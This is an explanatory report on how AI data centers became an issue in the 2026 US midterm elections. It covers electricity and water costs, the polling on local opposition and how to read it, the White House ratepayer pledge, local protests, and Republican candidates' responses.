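# AI and data centers as issues in the 2026 US midterm elections, and the October ABC/Post/Ipsos poll

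## What was being voted on, and what the polls could measure

In the United States midterm elections of 3 November 2026, candidates of both parties campaigned on data centers, the large buildings full of computers on which companies train and run artificial intelligence. On 21 October, ABC News, The Washington Post and the polling firm Ipsos published a national poll in which about two-thirds of Americans opposed building new ones. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported that even more opposed building them in their own communities. Commentators cited the poll to explain why data centers had become an issue in US Senate races. Whether it does explain this, and whether the issue changed who won, depends on how many of those opponents let data centers decide their vote. The headline figure on opposition does not measure that.

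### What an AI data center is

Companies have run small data centers, such as a room of servers in an office basement, for decades. The ones at issue in 2026 were far bigger. *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026), a Congressional Research Service primer for members of Congress, describes "hyperscale" centers as holding at least 5,000 servers on at least 10,000 square feet, with some covering a million square feet or more. Roughly half the electricity runs the computing equipment. Most of the rest runs the cooling, because nearly all the power a chip uses becomes heat.

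The largest AI site operating in November 2026 was at New Carlisle, Indiana. Amazon owns the chips there and the AI company Anthropic uses them. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) lists 18 working buildings, with an estimated capital cost of $39.3 billion and computers that can draw an estimated 1,037 megawatts. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Epoch, an outside research group, bases its estimates on satellite images, permits and what it knows of the chips. It thinks about 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure, which for New Carlisle means between 740 and 1,450 megawatts. The site may draw less than its capacity on a given day. Epoch expects another 14 buildings to bring that capacity to 1,925 megawatts in 2028.

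*Data Center Expansion in Virginia* reports that most new AI centers need 100 to 1,000 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 to 800,000 homes. New Carlisle is at the top of that range. Data centers of all kinds used about 4.7% of US electricity in 2024. Lawson and colleagues cite a government projection that this share will reach 9.5% to 15.3% by 2030, but they also cite a Goldman Sachs analysis that expected only 50–60% of the capacity due in the next year or two to open on time.

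Water use is harder to generalize about. *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?* (Cooley and Shimabuku, 2026) collects figures for 65 sites worldwide, mostly from Google's and Microsoft's own reports. Withdrawals ranged from 270 to 3.9 million gallons a day, with a median of 121,000. Much of the spread probably comes from the cooling method, since centers that evaporate water to shed heat need far more of it than those that blow outside air through the building, as New Carlisle does. The *Indiana Sustainability Fact Sheet* (2026) from AWS, Amazon's cloud computing arm, gives a total of 91.7 million liters for all the company's Indiana sites in 2025, or about 66,000 gallons a day. It also says the centers around New Carlisle use no cooling water from October to March.

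Annual averages, however, understate the strain that data centers with evaporative cooling put on water systems. Their demand peaks on the hottest days, when everyone else's does too, and a large site's summer peak is often more than a million gallons a day, according to *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026). That burdens a town's pipes and pumps even where the yearly total looks modest. Public water systems supply an estimated 97% of the water that US data centers use on site, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Water* (2026).

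Permission to build comes mainly from local and state government. Indiana's environmental agency handled Amazon's request to change its air permit at New Carlisle, and *Notice of 30-Day Period for Public Comment* (Indiana Department of Environmental Management, 2026) invited residents to respond. A separate notice (Indiana Department of Environmental Management, 2026) describes the agency's review of how building an Amazon campus there would affect several ditches and streams and two wetlands. Some of the rules behind such permits are federal, but state officials often apply them. States also decide where most power plants go.

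A US senator therefore has no vote on whether a given data center is built. Congress could intervene, and Lawson and colleagues list two bills that would halt construction nationwide until new laws protected other electricity customers, but neither had passed when they wrote in September 2026. Local control also helps to explain why data centers drew the anger. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) argues that people who are uneasy about AI have few ways to resist it, but they can fight a data center because it needs a local permit.

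### How a data center can change other people's bills

Fortune (2026) reports that the Electricity Law Initiative at Harvard Law School has identified two ways data center costs can reach other ratepayers. A utility can spread the cost of new lines and equipment over all its customers. Demand can also outgrow the supply of power plants, which raises the market price for everyone.

State or local regulators approve electricity rates, and they aim for revenue that covers the utility's costs. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours. Leaving fuel aside, it must charge 10 cents for each. Then a data center buys another 2 billion. If the equipment to serve it adds $100 million a year, the utility spreads $1.1 billion over 12 billion kilowatt-hours, and the rate falls to about 9.2 cents. If the equipment adds $400 million, the rate rises to about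 11.7 cents and every household pays the difference. The rate stays at 10 cents if the equipment adds $200 million.

(The sum assumes that everyone pays the same rate. Regulators can put data centers in a class of their own, and companies can agree to pay for what they need. AWS describes such an agreement with one Indiana utility, and puts the savings to existing customers at $1 billion over 15 years. That is the company's own estimate.)

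The market route works differently. One example is PJM, the organization that runs the grid for more than 65 million people in all or part of 13 states, including Ohio and a corner of Michigan. PJM pays power plants to promise that they will be available when demand is highest. It buys these promises, known as capacity, at auction, normally three years ahead. The aim, according to PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026), is to secure a target reserve at the least cost. Because the amount PJM buys depends on its forecast of demand, a data center that is forecast but not yet built can raise the price, and customers far away from it share the charge.

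Joseph Bowring, whose firm Monitoring Analytics is PJM's independent market monitor, told Utility Dive, a trade publication, that data centers accounted for $6.3 billion, or 38%, of the $16.4 billion in charges from the July 2026 auction. He put their share over the last four auctions at 46%. Customers will not pay the July charges until 2028, so those charges could not have been on bills at the election. But earlier auctions were already affecting power prices. Utility Dive (2026) reported from the monitor's figures that existing and forecast data centers accounted for 9% of PJM's wholesale power price in the first seven months of 2026 through capacity charges alone. That is about one cent per kilowatt-hour, or about $9 a month for a household using 900 kilowatt-hours, if the utility passes all of it on.

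*Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), from the energy consultancy E3, offers another estimate besides Bowring's. It attributes about half of the jump in capacity prices between the auctions for 2024/25 and 2025/26 to growth in demand, primarily from data centers, and the rest to plant retirements, changes to market rules, and other factors.

Outside PJM, the evidence that data centers have raised prices is much weaker. Lawson and colleagues summarize research at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that found spending on the grid, mostly to replace aging equipment and make it more resilient, was the main reason prices rose from 2019 to 2025. Prices generally fell in the states where data center demand grew most, as the 9.2-cent case above would suggest. But one modeling study projected that average national electricity costs would rise by 6% to 29%. A voter in Ohio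 who blamed data centers for part of a higher bill in 2026 therefore had good evidence, while voters in many other states were worrying about an increase that might come later.

### What the midterms decided

Midterms fall halfway through a president's four-year term. In 2026 voters filled all 435 seats in the House of Representatives and 35 of the 100 in the Senate, and most states also chose a governor. There was no national vote on data centers, so people who wanted to vote against them had to do so through a candidate, who also had a party and positions on other issues.

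Republicans held 53 Senate seats and Democrats held 47, including two independents who sided with them. Democrats needed a net gain of four seats to take control, because Vice President JD Vance, a Republican, would break ties in a 50–50 Senate. A majority would let them block many of President Trump's nominees, including any to the Supreme Court, as News From The States' *Democrats score control of US Senate in stunning midterm victory* (2026) explains. They gained the four seats on election night. Scripps News' *Democrats win control of U.S. Senate, reclaiming majority from Republicans* (2026) put the new majority at 51–49 or better, with votes still to count.

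In June that had looked like a long shot. News From The States' *Strong candidates in Alaska, Ohio seen as moving US Senate races* (2026) reported that Sabato's Crystal Ball, a forecasting newsletter at the University of Virginia, rated Alaska, Maine, Michigan and Ohio as toss-ups. Democrats had to win all four, along with several races where they were ahead. Winning Ohio's Republican-held seat would count toward the four seats they needed to gain, while winning Michigan would only keep a seat they already had. Kyle Kondik, one of the newsletter's writers, later argued that the White House had misread the public on data centers.

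Ohio had a special Senate election in November 2026 because Vance, who had won a six-year term in 2022, gave up the seat to become vice president. Governor Mike DeWine appointed his lieutenant governor, Jon Husted, to replace him. WCPO's *Governor DeWine picks Lt. Gov. Jon Husted to fill Senate seat* reported that the appointment would last until 15 December 2026 and that the election would fill the last two years of the term. Husted ran to keep the seat against Sherrod Brown, a Democrat who had lost Ohio's other Senate seat in 2024.

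### Samples, margins and salience

The October poll used Ipsos's KnowledgePanel, a standing group of respondents whom the firm recruits by randomly selecting home addresses. This makes it a probability-based panel, whereas many cheaper online polls rely on people who signed up on their own. Random selection gives nearly everyone a known chance of being asked, which the usual calculation of sampling error requires. It doesn't remove every source of error, because many people ignore the invitation. Pollsters then weight the answers so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age and education.

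The margin of error is the range around a figure that random sampling alone would produce 95 times in 100. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* give some answer, it is

1.96 × √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,320 adult citizens about local data centers in June and July 2026, and 61% were opposed. The formula gives a margin of error of 2.6 percentage points either way, and weighting usually makes the true margin somewhat larger. Because the margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, a subgroup a quarter the size of the sample has twice the margin, so a figure for one party's supporters is less precise than the overall figure. The gap between two candidates is also less precise than either candidate's share. In a state poll of 600 people with one candidate at 48% and the other at 45%, the margin is about 4 points on each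 share but nearly 8 on the three-point lead.

Earlier in 2026, Navigator Research found that 36% supported a data center in their community, 32% opposed one and 32% were unsure. Opinion moved in the months before Annenberg's survey, but many people also seem not to have settled on a view, since about a third were unsure. CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* similarly reports in its full headline that few people said they knew a lot about data centers.

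Even a settled opinion may have no effect on a vote. Political scientists call the weight of an issue in someone's vote its salience. Imagine a state with 1,000 voters, 700 of whom oppose new data centers and 300 of whom favor them. One candidate opposes the data centers, the other supports them, and without the issue each would get 500 votes. Suppose only 20 people care enough to vote on it, 14 opponents and 6 supporters, and half of each group already preferred the candidate who agrees with them. The other half switch, so the candidate who opposes data centers gains seven votes and loses three, winning 504 to 496. Although 70 percent of voters oppose data centers, the issue shifts the margin by 0.8 points, enough to decide only a very close race.

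The size of the swing depends on who the 20 are, but the poll would look the same regardless. If all 20 are opponents of data centers, ten switch and the swing is 2 points. If both candidates publicly oppose data centers, nobody has a reason to switch over the issue, however many people care about it.

Asking voters to name their most important issue helps, but it can undercount concern about AI and data centers. Brookings notes that candidates were linking data centers, electric rates and the cost of living in a single message. A voter who named prices as their top issue might have been thinking of groceries, or of a power bill and a nearby data center.

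## The White House push and the growth of opposition, July 2025 to July 2026

On 23 July 2025, the White House published a national plan for artificial intelligence, and President Trump signed an order to speed up permits for data centers. In March 2025, 51% of registered voters had supported building data centers in their local area and 26% had opposed it, according to Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026). When the firm asked again in April 2026, 65% were opposed.

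### Faster permits

The plan set out 90 actions for dozens of federal agencies (Marshall, 2025, *White House unveils sweeping AI action plan to remake grid*). It treated electricity and permits as the main obstacles to infrastructure, and the White House (2025) summed up the approach as "Build, Baby, Build!" *America's AI Action Plan*, the official White House summary, contrasts American energy capacity, stagnant since the 1970s, with China's rapid grid construction. According to the plan, as quoted in a memo from the law firm Davis Polk (2025), environmental permitting made it "almost impossible" to build fast enough. The plan also called for keeping existing power plants from closing early and using backup generators when demand peaks (Utility Dive).

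The plan only made recommendations, but the order Trump signed the same day, the White House's *Executive Order 14318* (2025), gave federal agencies instructions. It applies to any data center that needs more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI, and New Carlisle is about ten times that size. It also applies to the power lines, generators and chip factories they depend on, if the sponsor commits at least $500 million.

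For these projects, the Commerce Secretary had to set up financial support, which could include loans, grants and tax incentives. Agencies had to look for "categorical exclusions", which are classes of project that can skip a full environmental review because they normally do little harm. Federal money covering less than half of a project's cost would also be presumed not to trigger a review. The Interior and Energy Departments were to offer sites on federal land, and the Defense Department could lease out land on military bases. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was to rewrite rules under the clean air and clean water laws.

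These provisions bind federal agencies. The order does not change local zoning or state regulation of electricity rates, which most of the later fights over data centers were about, and it has no provision about household bills.

### The administration's case

The administration's most ambitious argument is about China. Leadership in AI depends on computing power, which depends on electricity, and China has been adding electricity faster. The whole country would share the economic and military benefits of staying ahead, but the town where a data center is built has to live with the noise and the loss of farmland. Every town therefore has a reason to refuse and hope that another one accepts. If enough of them refuse, companies will build in other countries or build less. Someone who accepts these premises has a good reason to want the national government to make building easier and to ensure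 that the towns that agree benefit from it.

In a press release, EPA (2026) described the administration's idea of a good data center as one that hires locally, generates its own power and returns any surplus to the grid. Supporters add that data centers pay a lot of local tax, which can hold down property taxes for everyone else. Some support came from outside the Republican Party. Tim Burga, who leads Ohio's main union federation, told reporters that data centers were creating good union jobs in construction and maintenance.

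The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The data center backlash coming to key midterm battlegrounds* cites experts who expect data centers to create thousands of short-term construction jobs but fewer permanent ones. The tax benefit depends on what a state gives up to attract them. In Ohio, an independent report estimated that tax breaks for data centers had cost the state more than $1 billion in a single year, and Governor Mike DeWine, a Republican, paused new tax breaks in May 2026.

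The China argument persuaded few people, though it is harder to refute. In May 2026, the Rainey Center, a policy group sympathetic to data centers, asked 1,010 registered voters to rank seven goals for data center policy. Only 10% put beating China first, and 36% put it last (*Data Centers*, 2026). Asked to choose, 48% would put local concerns about electricity and water first even if more data centers went overseas, and 28% would make it easier to build at home. Republicans split evenly, at 39% each.

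### The March 2026 pledge

By early 2026 the administration was trying to address complaints about electricity bills. In January it reached an agreement with Mid-Atlantic governors. According to the EPA, the agreement would bring more than $15 billion of new power plants into PJM, the grid that includes Ohio, and make data centers pay for the plants built for them. Trump announced a Ratepayer Protection Pledge in the State of the Union address on 24 February. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed it at the White House on 4 March.

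Three of the five commitments in the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) concern electricity bills. The companies agreed to build, bring or buy enough new power supply to meet their needs, to pay for the grid upgrades their data centers require, and to pay for the power and equipment brought online for them whether or not they use the electricity. The third commitment protects other customers if a company scales back its plans after a utility has spent the money. The other two commitments cover local hiring and the use of backup generators during shortages.

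Under Trump's accompanying *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (White House, 2026), the companies go further than promising to pay and "guarantee" that their energy needs will not increase household electricity costs. But the pledge itself has no penalty for breaking it and no procedure for deciding whether a company has. The companies are to "voluntarily negotiate" their rates with utilities and states. A state regulator could then make those rates binding, but the pledge does not require this.

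On the day of the signing, Colman, Miller and Long (2026) reported in *Trump and AI leaders tout his 'build your own power plant' pledge* that energy market experts thought the pledge would not work even if every company kept its word. A company that pays for its own power lines can still raise the market price of electricity for everybody if its data center opens before the new power plant does.

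In a later study of Texas, *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) modeled what would happen if 371 announced projects, totaling 38.9 gigawatts, went ahead by 2030. In one representative case, household electricity costs rose by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about $15 a month for a household using 900 kilowatt-hours. Higher wholesale prices made up 68% of the increase and transmission charges the other 32%, so a promise to pay for grid upgrades would address only the smaller part. Allowing new gas plants near the data centers cut the increase to 0.92 cents. If Texas is any guide, the commitment to bring new power is more valuable than the promise to pay for grid upgrades, but even that may fall well short of guaranteeing that household bills won't rise.

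In the Rainey Center's May poll, only 9% of voters had heard that the companies had signed the pledge. 56% supported it after hearing a generous description that had Trump "requiring" companies to generate their own electricity. When told in a later question that the pledge was voluntary, 61% wanted Congress to make it law and 15% thought it was enough as it stood.

On 23 July 2026 Trump extended the pledge to governors, state legislators, developers and power providers. The administration said the pledge would now cover 80% of the power delivered to American homes and businesses. That figure doesn't measure the pledge's effect on household bills.

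### Had data centers raised household bills?

Up to 2024, data centers probably had not raised household electric bills in most of the country. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, estimated that data centers had slightly lowered household electricity rates. Two of the three work at EPRI, a research institute that power companies fund, so their method is worth examining.

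The effect of data centers on electricity prices is hard to measure because companies choose where to build. If they pick states where power is cheap and likely to stay cheap, states with many data centers will have low prices even if the data centers push prices up. Watten and colleagues needed something that affected where data centers went but had no other connection with electricity prices, so they used the length of interstate highway that federal planners had mapped out for each state in 1947. They then looked at how prices changed in states where the old highway plan predicted more data centers.

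They found that 10% more data center capacity lowered the average household rate by about 0.4%. Capacity in the average customer's state grew by 160% from 2019 to 2024, which by that estimate made the rate about 6% lower than it would otherwise have been. The highway plan is a fairly weak predictor of data centers, which can make this method unreliable. The researchers also ran a test designed for weak predictors, and it still ruled out a price increase. No test can fully establish that the highways had no other link to electricity prices after allowing for each state's population and economy.

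Their explanation, which also underlies the earlier 9.2-cent example, is that a big new customer helps pay for equipment everyone already needs. Other findings are mostly similar. E3 studied Virginia, the world's largest data center market, for a state commission and found no evidence that costs had shifted from data centers to households in the past. But E3 also cites a Georgia Tech working paper that found a small average increase in rates in a subset of counties after the first data center arrived.

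This is consistent with the evidence from PJM, where supply is short. Watten and colleagues used data that end in 2024, before PJM's customers began paying the much higher capacity prices, and they warn that supply limits could reverse their finding. *Retail Electricity Prices* (2026), by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and The Brattle Group, gives the same warning and cites recent trends in PJM as the example.

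By early summer 2026, 53% of people already blamed data centers for higher electricity prices, up from 28% in the summer of 2025, according to Heatmap Pro polls cited in *Rising Electricity Rates*. Their bills had gone up. Watten and colleagues note that average rates grew by 5.2% a year from 2021 to 2024, about as fast as other prices. But households see the dollar amount on their bills, and by 2026 a large new data center nearby was an obvious thing to blame.

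### From local disputes to a day of protest

Polls can overstate how much of the opposition was about electricity bills, depending on how they ask. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University read opponents three possible reasons, and 72% agreed that electricity costs were one of theirs, compared with 64% for water use and 41% for noise. When Gallup let opponents answer in their own words in April, only about one in five mentioned economic harms of any kind, including higher utility bills. 18% mentioned energy use, 18% mentioned water, and about one in five mentioned traffic, crowding or better uses for the land. Harvard's Salata Institute took a similar view in *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026), arguing that the effects people expected a data center to have on life in their community mattered more than its possible effects on their power bills.

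In Hilliard, a suburb of Columbus, Ohio, Amazon's cloud computing arm broke ground on a site that runs from a playground to near an elementary school. Annette Singh, whose child goes to the school, began collecting signatures for a statewide ban and told reporters about no longer seeing deer in the trees by the park. In Frederick County, Maryland, the activist Elizabeth Bauer had accepted an Amazon project until it grew by about 1,000 acres, according to Kubersky (2026), in *US citizens are ramping up pressure on data centers*.

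Some of these campaigns won. Wisconsin Public Radio reported that public opposition had led to the cancellation or shelving of projects in DeForest and Menomonie. TechRadar's *US conservatives organize nationwide day of protest* reports that local groups had delayed or canceled projects worth more than $130 billion, though a delay may cost a company little and a cancellation may only move the project elsewhere.

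Towns and counties then began to make rules for all data centers instead of fighting them one at a time. More than a dozen in Michigan had passed moratoriums by February 2026, according to FiftyPlusOne's *Americans want AI for work, but oppose data centers near home*. In June, voters in Monterey Park, California, approved the country's first permanent local ban, with more than 86% in favor. Lawmakers in more than 10 states introduced bills to pause construction. *Will data center backlash decide the midterms?* (Mathis, 2026) reports that New York Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, approved the first statewide moratorium in July. Republican-run Texas also paused permits for large data centers, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026).

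National politicians were more cautious. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a nationwide pause, but The Philadelphia Inquirer found in June that few candidates in competitive races had backed it, even among those Sanders had endorsed. Both parties had to consider an industry that was spending tens of millions of dollars on the campaign, and Democrats also had to consider the construction unions. Most candidates instead said, as the White House did, that data centers should pay for their own electricity.

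The first attempt at a national movement came from the right. Humans First, chaired by Amy Kremer, an early leader of the 2009 Tea Party protests, called a day of protest for 18 July. In Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026), Kremer accused politicians in Washington of doing the bidding of "big AI billionaires" and ignoring the conservative base. Reuters' *Data center opponents stage 142 protests across 42 US states* (2026) counted 18 events in Texas, more than in any other state, and 11 in Georgia. Some organizers were left-wing. Kremer and several others said they did not support moratoriums, and the groups more often demanded openness about planned projects, union jobs and ways to hold developers to their promises.

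The crowds were small. About a dozen people protested in Atlanta, about a dozen in Tyler, Texas, and around 50 in the California desert, in temperatures above 100 degrees. Humans First had no national count, but if 50 had been typical, the 142 protests would have drawn about 7,000 people. The protests are good evidence that opponents were spread across the country and across parties, but not that many people considered this the main issue in politics. Only 8% of opponents had a data center nearby to protest against, according to Bove (2026) in *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally*.

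### How opinion moved

Polls on local data centers from 2025 and early 2026 can look contradictory. The table below lists the main ones. Its last column gives opponents as a share of those who took a side, excluding anyone who was unsure or neutral.

| Pollster | Dates | Respondents | Location in the question | Support | Oppose | Opposed, of those taking a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change Research | March 2025 | Registered voters | Local area | 51% | 26% | 34% |
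| Navigator Research | 4–8 Dec. 2025 | 1,000 registered voters | Local community | 36% | 32% | 47% |
| Change Research | 5–10 Dec. 2025 | 1,520 registered voters | Local area | 36% | 52% | 59% |
| Annenberg | 17 Feb.–20 Mar. 2026 | 1,330 adults | "In your area" | 21% | 49% | 70% |
| Gallup | 2–18 Mar. 2026 | Adults | Local area | About 25% | 71% | About 74% |
| Quinnipiac | 19–23 Mar. 2026 | 1,397 adults | "In your community" | 24% | 65% | 73% |
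| Change Research | 3–7 Apr. 2026 | 2,702 registered voters | Local area | 25–26% | 65% | 72% |
| Annenberg | 16 June–19 July 2026 | 1,320 adults | "In your area" | 14% | 61% | 81% |

Three polls conducted at about the same time in March 2026 found 49%, 65% and 71% of respondents opposed to local data centers. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked whether people would "support or oppose the building of an AI data center in your community". Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* also specified data centers for artificial intelligence. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about "new data centers in your area" without mentioning AI, and 30% of its respondents chose neither support nor opposition.

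That middle group probably accounts for most of the gap. Without it, the three pollsters' results are only about four points apart, as the last column shows. Mentioning AI seems to matter less. Change Research asked its April question with and without the mention, and the answers about local data centers barely changed.

In December 2025, Navigator and Change Research polled in almost the same week and both found 36% in support. Change Research found opposition 20 points higher, probably because far fewer of its respondents were recorded as unsure. Navigator also found that a majority had heard little or nothing about new data centers being built.

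Opposition also rises as the proposed data center gets closer to home. In Change Research's April poll, 53% opposed building data centers across the country, 65% in their local area, and 73–74% on property near their home. A June survey memo from Climate Power (2026), an advocacy group, reported more support than opposition nationally, 43% to 34%, but voters in the same survey opposed data centers in their own community. In Gallup's March survey, 53% opposed a nuclear power plant in their area, 18 points fewer than opposed a data center.

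All this makes it risky to measure change by comparing one pollster's number with another's. Opposition did not more than double between Navigator's 32% in December and Gallup's 71% in March, or then fall ten points to Annenberg's 61% in June and July.

Annenberg's two surveys avoid the problem because they asked the same question with identical wording and answer options. They also surveyed mostly the same people, with 1,241 respondents taking part in both. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that opposition rose 11.8 points between the full samples (95% confidence interval, 6.9 to 16.6) and 12.5 points among the people who answered twice (9.0 to 16.1).

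The second interval is narrower for a simple reason. With two separate samples, part of any change may come from having happened to reach different people. If each survey has a standard error of *s*, the difference between them has a standard error of √2 × *s*, or about 1.41*s*. When the same people answer twice, and their answers have a correlation of *r*, this becomes

√(2(1 − *r*)) × *s*

The correlation for this question was 0.55, which gives about 0.95*s*, though the published interval shrinks a little less than that. This correlation also means that many people changed their answers, some toward support. Being interviewed about AI in March may have made a few people pay more attention to data centers afterward, a weakness of any panel. That seems unlikely to explain a 12-point rise, particularly as Change Research also found a large rise, using separate surveys that began a year earlier.

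Opposition rose from 39% to 54% among Republicans and from 57% to 69% among Democrats. The party samples are too small to tell whether Republicans moved more. But Quinnipiac found 56% of Republicans opposed in March and Change Research found 53–55% in April, so most Republicans probably opposed a data center in their own area well before the fall campaign. Among people over 65, who vote at high rates, opposition rose from 41% to 57%.

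Over the same four months, Annenberg's measures of opinion on AI in general hardly changed. The share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42% to 39%, and the share saying the government had done too little to regulate it went from 65% to 68%. Both changes are within the margin of error. People who never used AI were much more likely than heavy users to expect it to harm the country (54% to 29%), but the two groups opposed a local data center at similar rates (64% and 60%).

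In the spring and summer of 2026, people turned against data centers in particular, though unease about AI may have contributed. Quinnipiac found that the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives had already risen from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026.

### Whether voters ranked it as a top issue

There is much less evidence on how much these issues matter to voters. Navigator's December 2025 report concluded that few people considered AI a top issue. In a poll described in E&E News' *What do people know about data centers?*, neither AI nor data centers was among adults' top two concerns, which were the cost of living, named by 50%, and the poor state of the economy. Annenberg, which has the best evidence on how opinion changed, did not ask people how much the issue mattered to their vote.

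The closest measure in its surveys is strong opposition, which rose from 31% to 44%. That was slightly more than the rise in opposition as a whole, so the growth did not come only from undecided people becoming mildly opposed. In the poll that E&E News described, support for a local data center halved when the question added $10 to monthly energy bills, which suggests how opposition to data centers could merge with worry about the cost of living.

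In the Rainey Center's May poll, respondents were evenly split over which party they trusted more on data center construction, with 38% choosing each. Even a voter who put data centers first would therefore have had trouble choosing a party, and a good deal depended on what individual candidates said about the issue in their own states.

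## Republican candidates move away from the White House, August to October 2026

On 19 August 2026, Axios published a private memo from the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), the campaign arm of Senate Republicans. The committee told leading AI companies that public anger at data centers was endangering the party's Senate seat in Ohio. Several Republican candidates had already begun to distance themselves from President Trump on the issue, and more did so in the following weeks. Most changed only what they said. A few had the power to slow construction, but only some of them used it.

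### The memo to the AI companies

The one-page memo was headed "Ohio Data Center Risk". According to Axios' *GOP issues stark warning to AI companies*, the committee wrote that Democrats had made data centers the "centerpiece" of their campaign against Senator Jon Husted, who had courted the industry as lieutenant governor, and that the attacks were working. It called data centers the "de facto opponent" of Sherrod Brown, the Democratic nominee. The committee's polling, quoted in Lumetta's *Data Center Backlash Becomes September Surprise*, indicated that these attacks worked better than traditional ones because they told voters something new.

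The committee also feared that Democrats elsewhere would copy Brown. It wrote that if Husted lost and data centers got the blame, politicians across the country would "not go near the next one". It called data centers a "sleeper issue for the entire election cycle" and expected the campaign against them to spread far beyond Ohio unless opinion changed quickly.

The NRSC wanted the companies to change that opinion by explaining "who benefits, who pays, and why a community should want one". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The data center backlash bursts into the midterms* (2026) described the memo as a desperate plea for the industry to pay for an advertising campaign.

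The committee's account of the voters needs some discounting. It was trying to persuade companies to spend money, so it had reason to present the race as winnable and data centers as the main obstacle. Newsweek's *Republicans Turn on Data Centers After GOP Warns of Election Risk* (2026) reports that the memo described a "dead heat", although a Fox News poll from the week before had Brown ahead by 8 points. A party committee that expects to lose a seat may also prefer to blame an industry. One Republican operative, quoted in Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election*, accused Republican groups including the NRSC of trying to "shake down" tech companies while holding back money already raised from them. Mark Weaver, a Republican consultant in Ohio, told Lumetta that data centers still ranked low among the things that would decide votes.

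However, the memo was private, and a party committee seldom gains from writing that one of its own senators is in trouble, so the NRSC probably believed that the attacks were hurting Husted. The memo is poor evidence of how much they were hurting him.

The committee also tested a reply to the attacks. The Washington Examiner's *GOP gives candidates room to break on data centers* (2026) quotes the committee's finding that Americans preferred, "by overwhelming margins", a Republican who would allow data centers only where local voters approved them and the companies paid for their own power and water. The alternative was a Democrat who wanted to stop all construction, which "will cause America to lose the AI race to China".

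The comparison was lopsided because the Republican's position included two popular conditions, while the Democrat's was tied to a harmful consequence. Few Democrats in competitive races had backed a national halt. The Republican's advantage might have disappeared against a Democrat who wanted the same conditions.

The conditions do seem to matter to voters, however. In an Echelon Insights poll that Lumetta describes, 52% thought local governments should ban data centers. Support for a ban fell to 34% when respondents were asked about data centers that would pay taxes to fund schools, fund property tax cuts and invest in local water projects. Republicans therefore had some reason to think they could find a position between Trump's enthusiasm and a ban.

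### Trump's defense of data centers

On the day Axios published the memo, Trump told reporters that data centers "could use a little public relations help". Like the NRSC, he treated the opposition mainly as a failure to explain the benefits. *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm* (Levy, 2026) reports that Trump said he would "absolutely want" a data center if he were a mayor or governor, because of the jobs and taxes. In an interview the same week, quoted in *The GOP'S Data Center Panic* (Elliott, 2026), he said that communities turning them down were "making a mistake".

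But Trump did not demand that Republicans agree. "If a Republican's against the data center, that's OK with me," he told reporters, according to the Washington Examiner.

Trump was harsher toward the communities themselves on 31 August, when he claimed on Truth Social, his platform, that people speaking out against data centers must want to "end up being backwards and poor" (Herrington, 2026, *Trump Says Communities That Oppose Data Centers Will End Up 'Backwards'*). In the same post, he wrote that other places wanted the data centers, that people who killed the "Golden Goose" would have only themselves to blame, and that China "could not be happier" with the opposition (Willis, 2026, *Trump rages that angry towns defying his key priority will wind up*).

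Vice President JD Vance took a softer position the same day, before flying to Michigan to campaign for Republicans including the Senate nominee Mike Rogers, who wanted a one-year moratorium in the state. Vance told reporters that "probably 99%" of the backlash came from places where a data center meant higher electricity bills, and that data centers that returned power to the grid would not be very controversial. That figure is hard to reconcile with Gallup's April survey, in which only about one in five opponents mentioned economic harms unprompted. A promise about bills also wouldn't have addressed worries about water, land or traffic.

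Trump's argument about taxes has better support. Lumetta reports that officials in Loudoun County, Virginia, expected data centers to provide 45% of local tax revenue, about $1.3 billion. But Loudoun has so many data centers that people call it "Data Center Alley", and it was one of the country's most affluent counties before they came. A town with one data center and a generous tax break should expect much less revenue.

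There was also a little evidence for the remark about China. On 27 August, the safety team at the social network X identified a Chinese network of 200,000 automated accounts that had stirred up anger about data centers, though only about 200 of them posted consistently on the subject. The network can't account for opposition in surveys that recruit people at random, or for residents turning up at council meetings.

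On 29 September, Trump had lunch at the White House with the heads of the largest AI companies and some of their suppliers, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. They signed a one-page voluntary accord, which Trump called "morally binding". The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* lists its four measures: outside audits, oversight by a committee of the board, internal monitoring of AI models, and an internal team to check that the monitoring works. The measures concern the safety of AI systems and do not cover where companies build data centers or who pays for the electricity.

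Trump said that day that the tech executives had agreed to calm local opposition to data centers by giving more money to schools or taking steps to reduce energy costs, according to *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). He predicted that data centers were "going to be very popular," but said they would have to go overseas or to other locations if the opposition continued.

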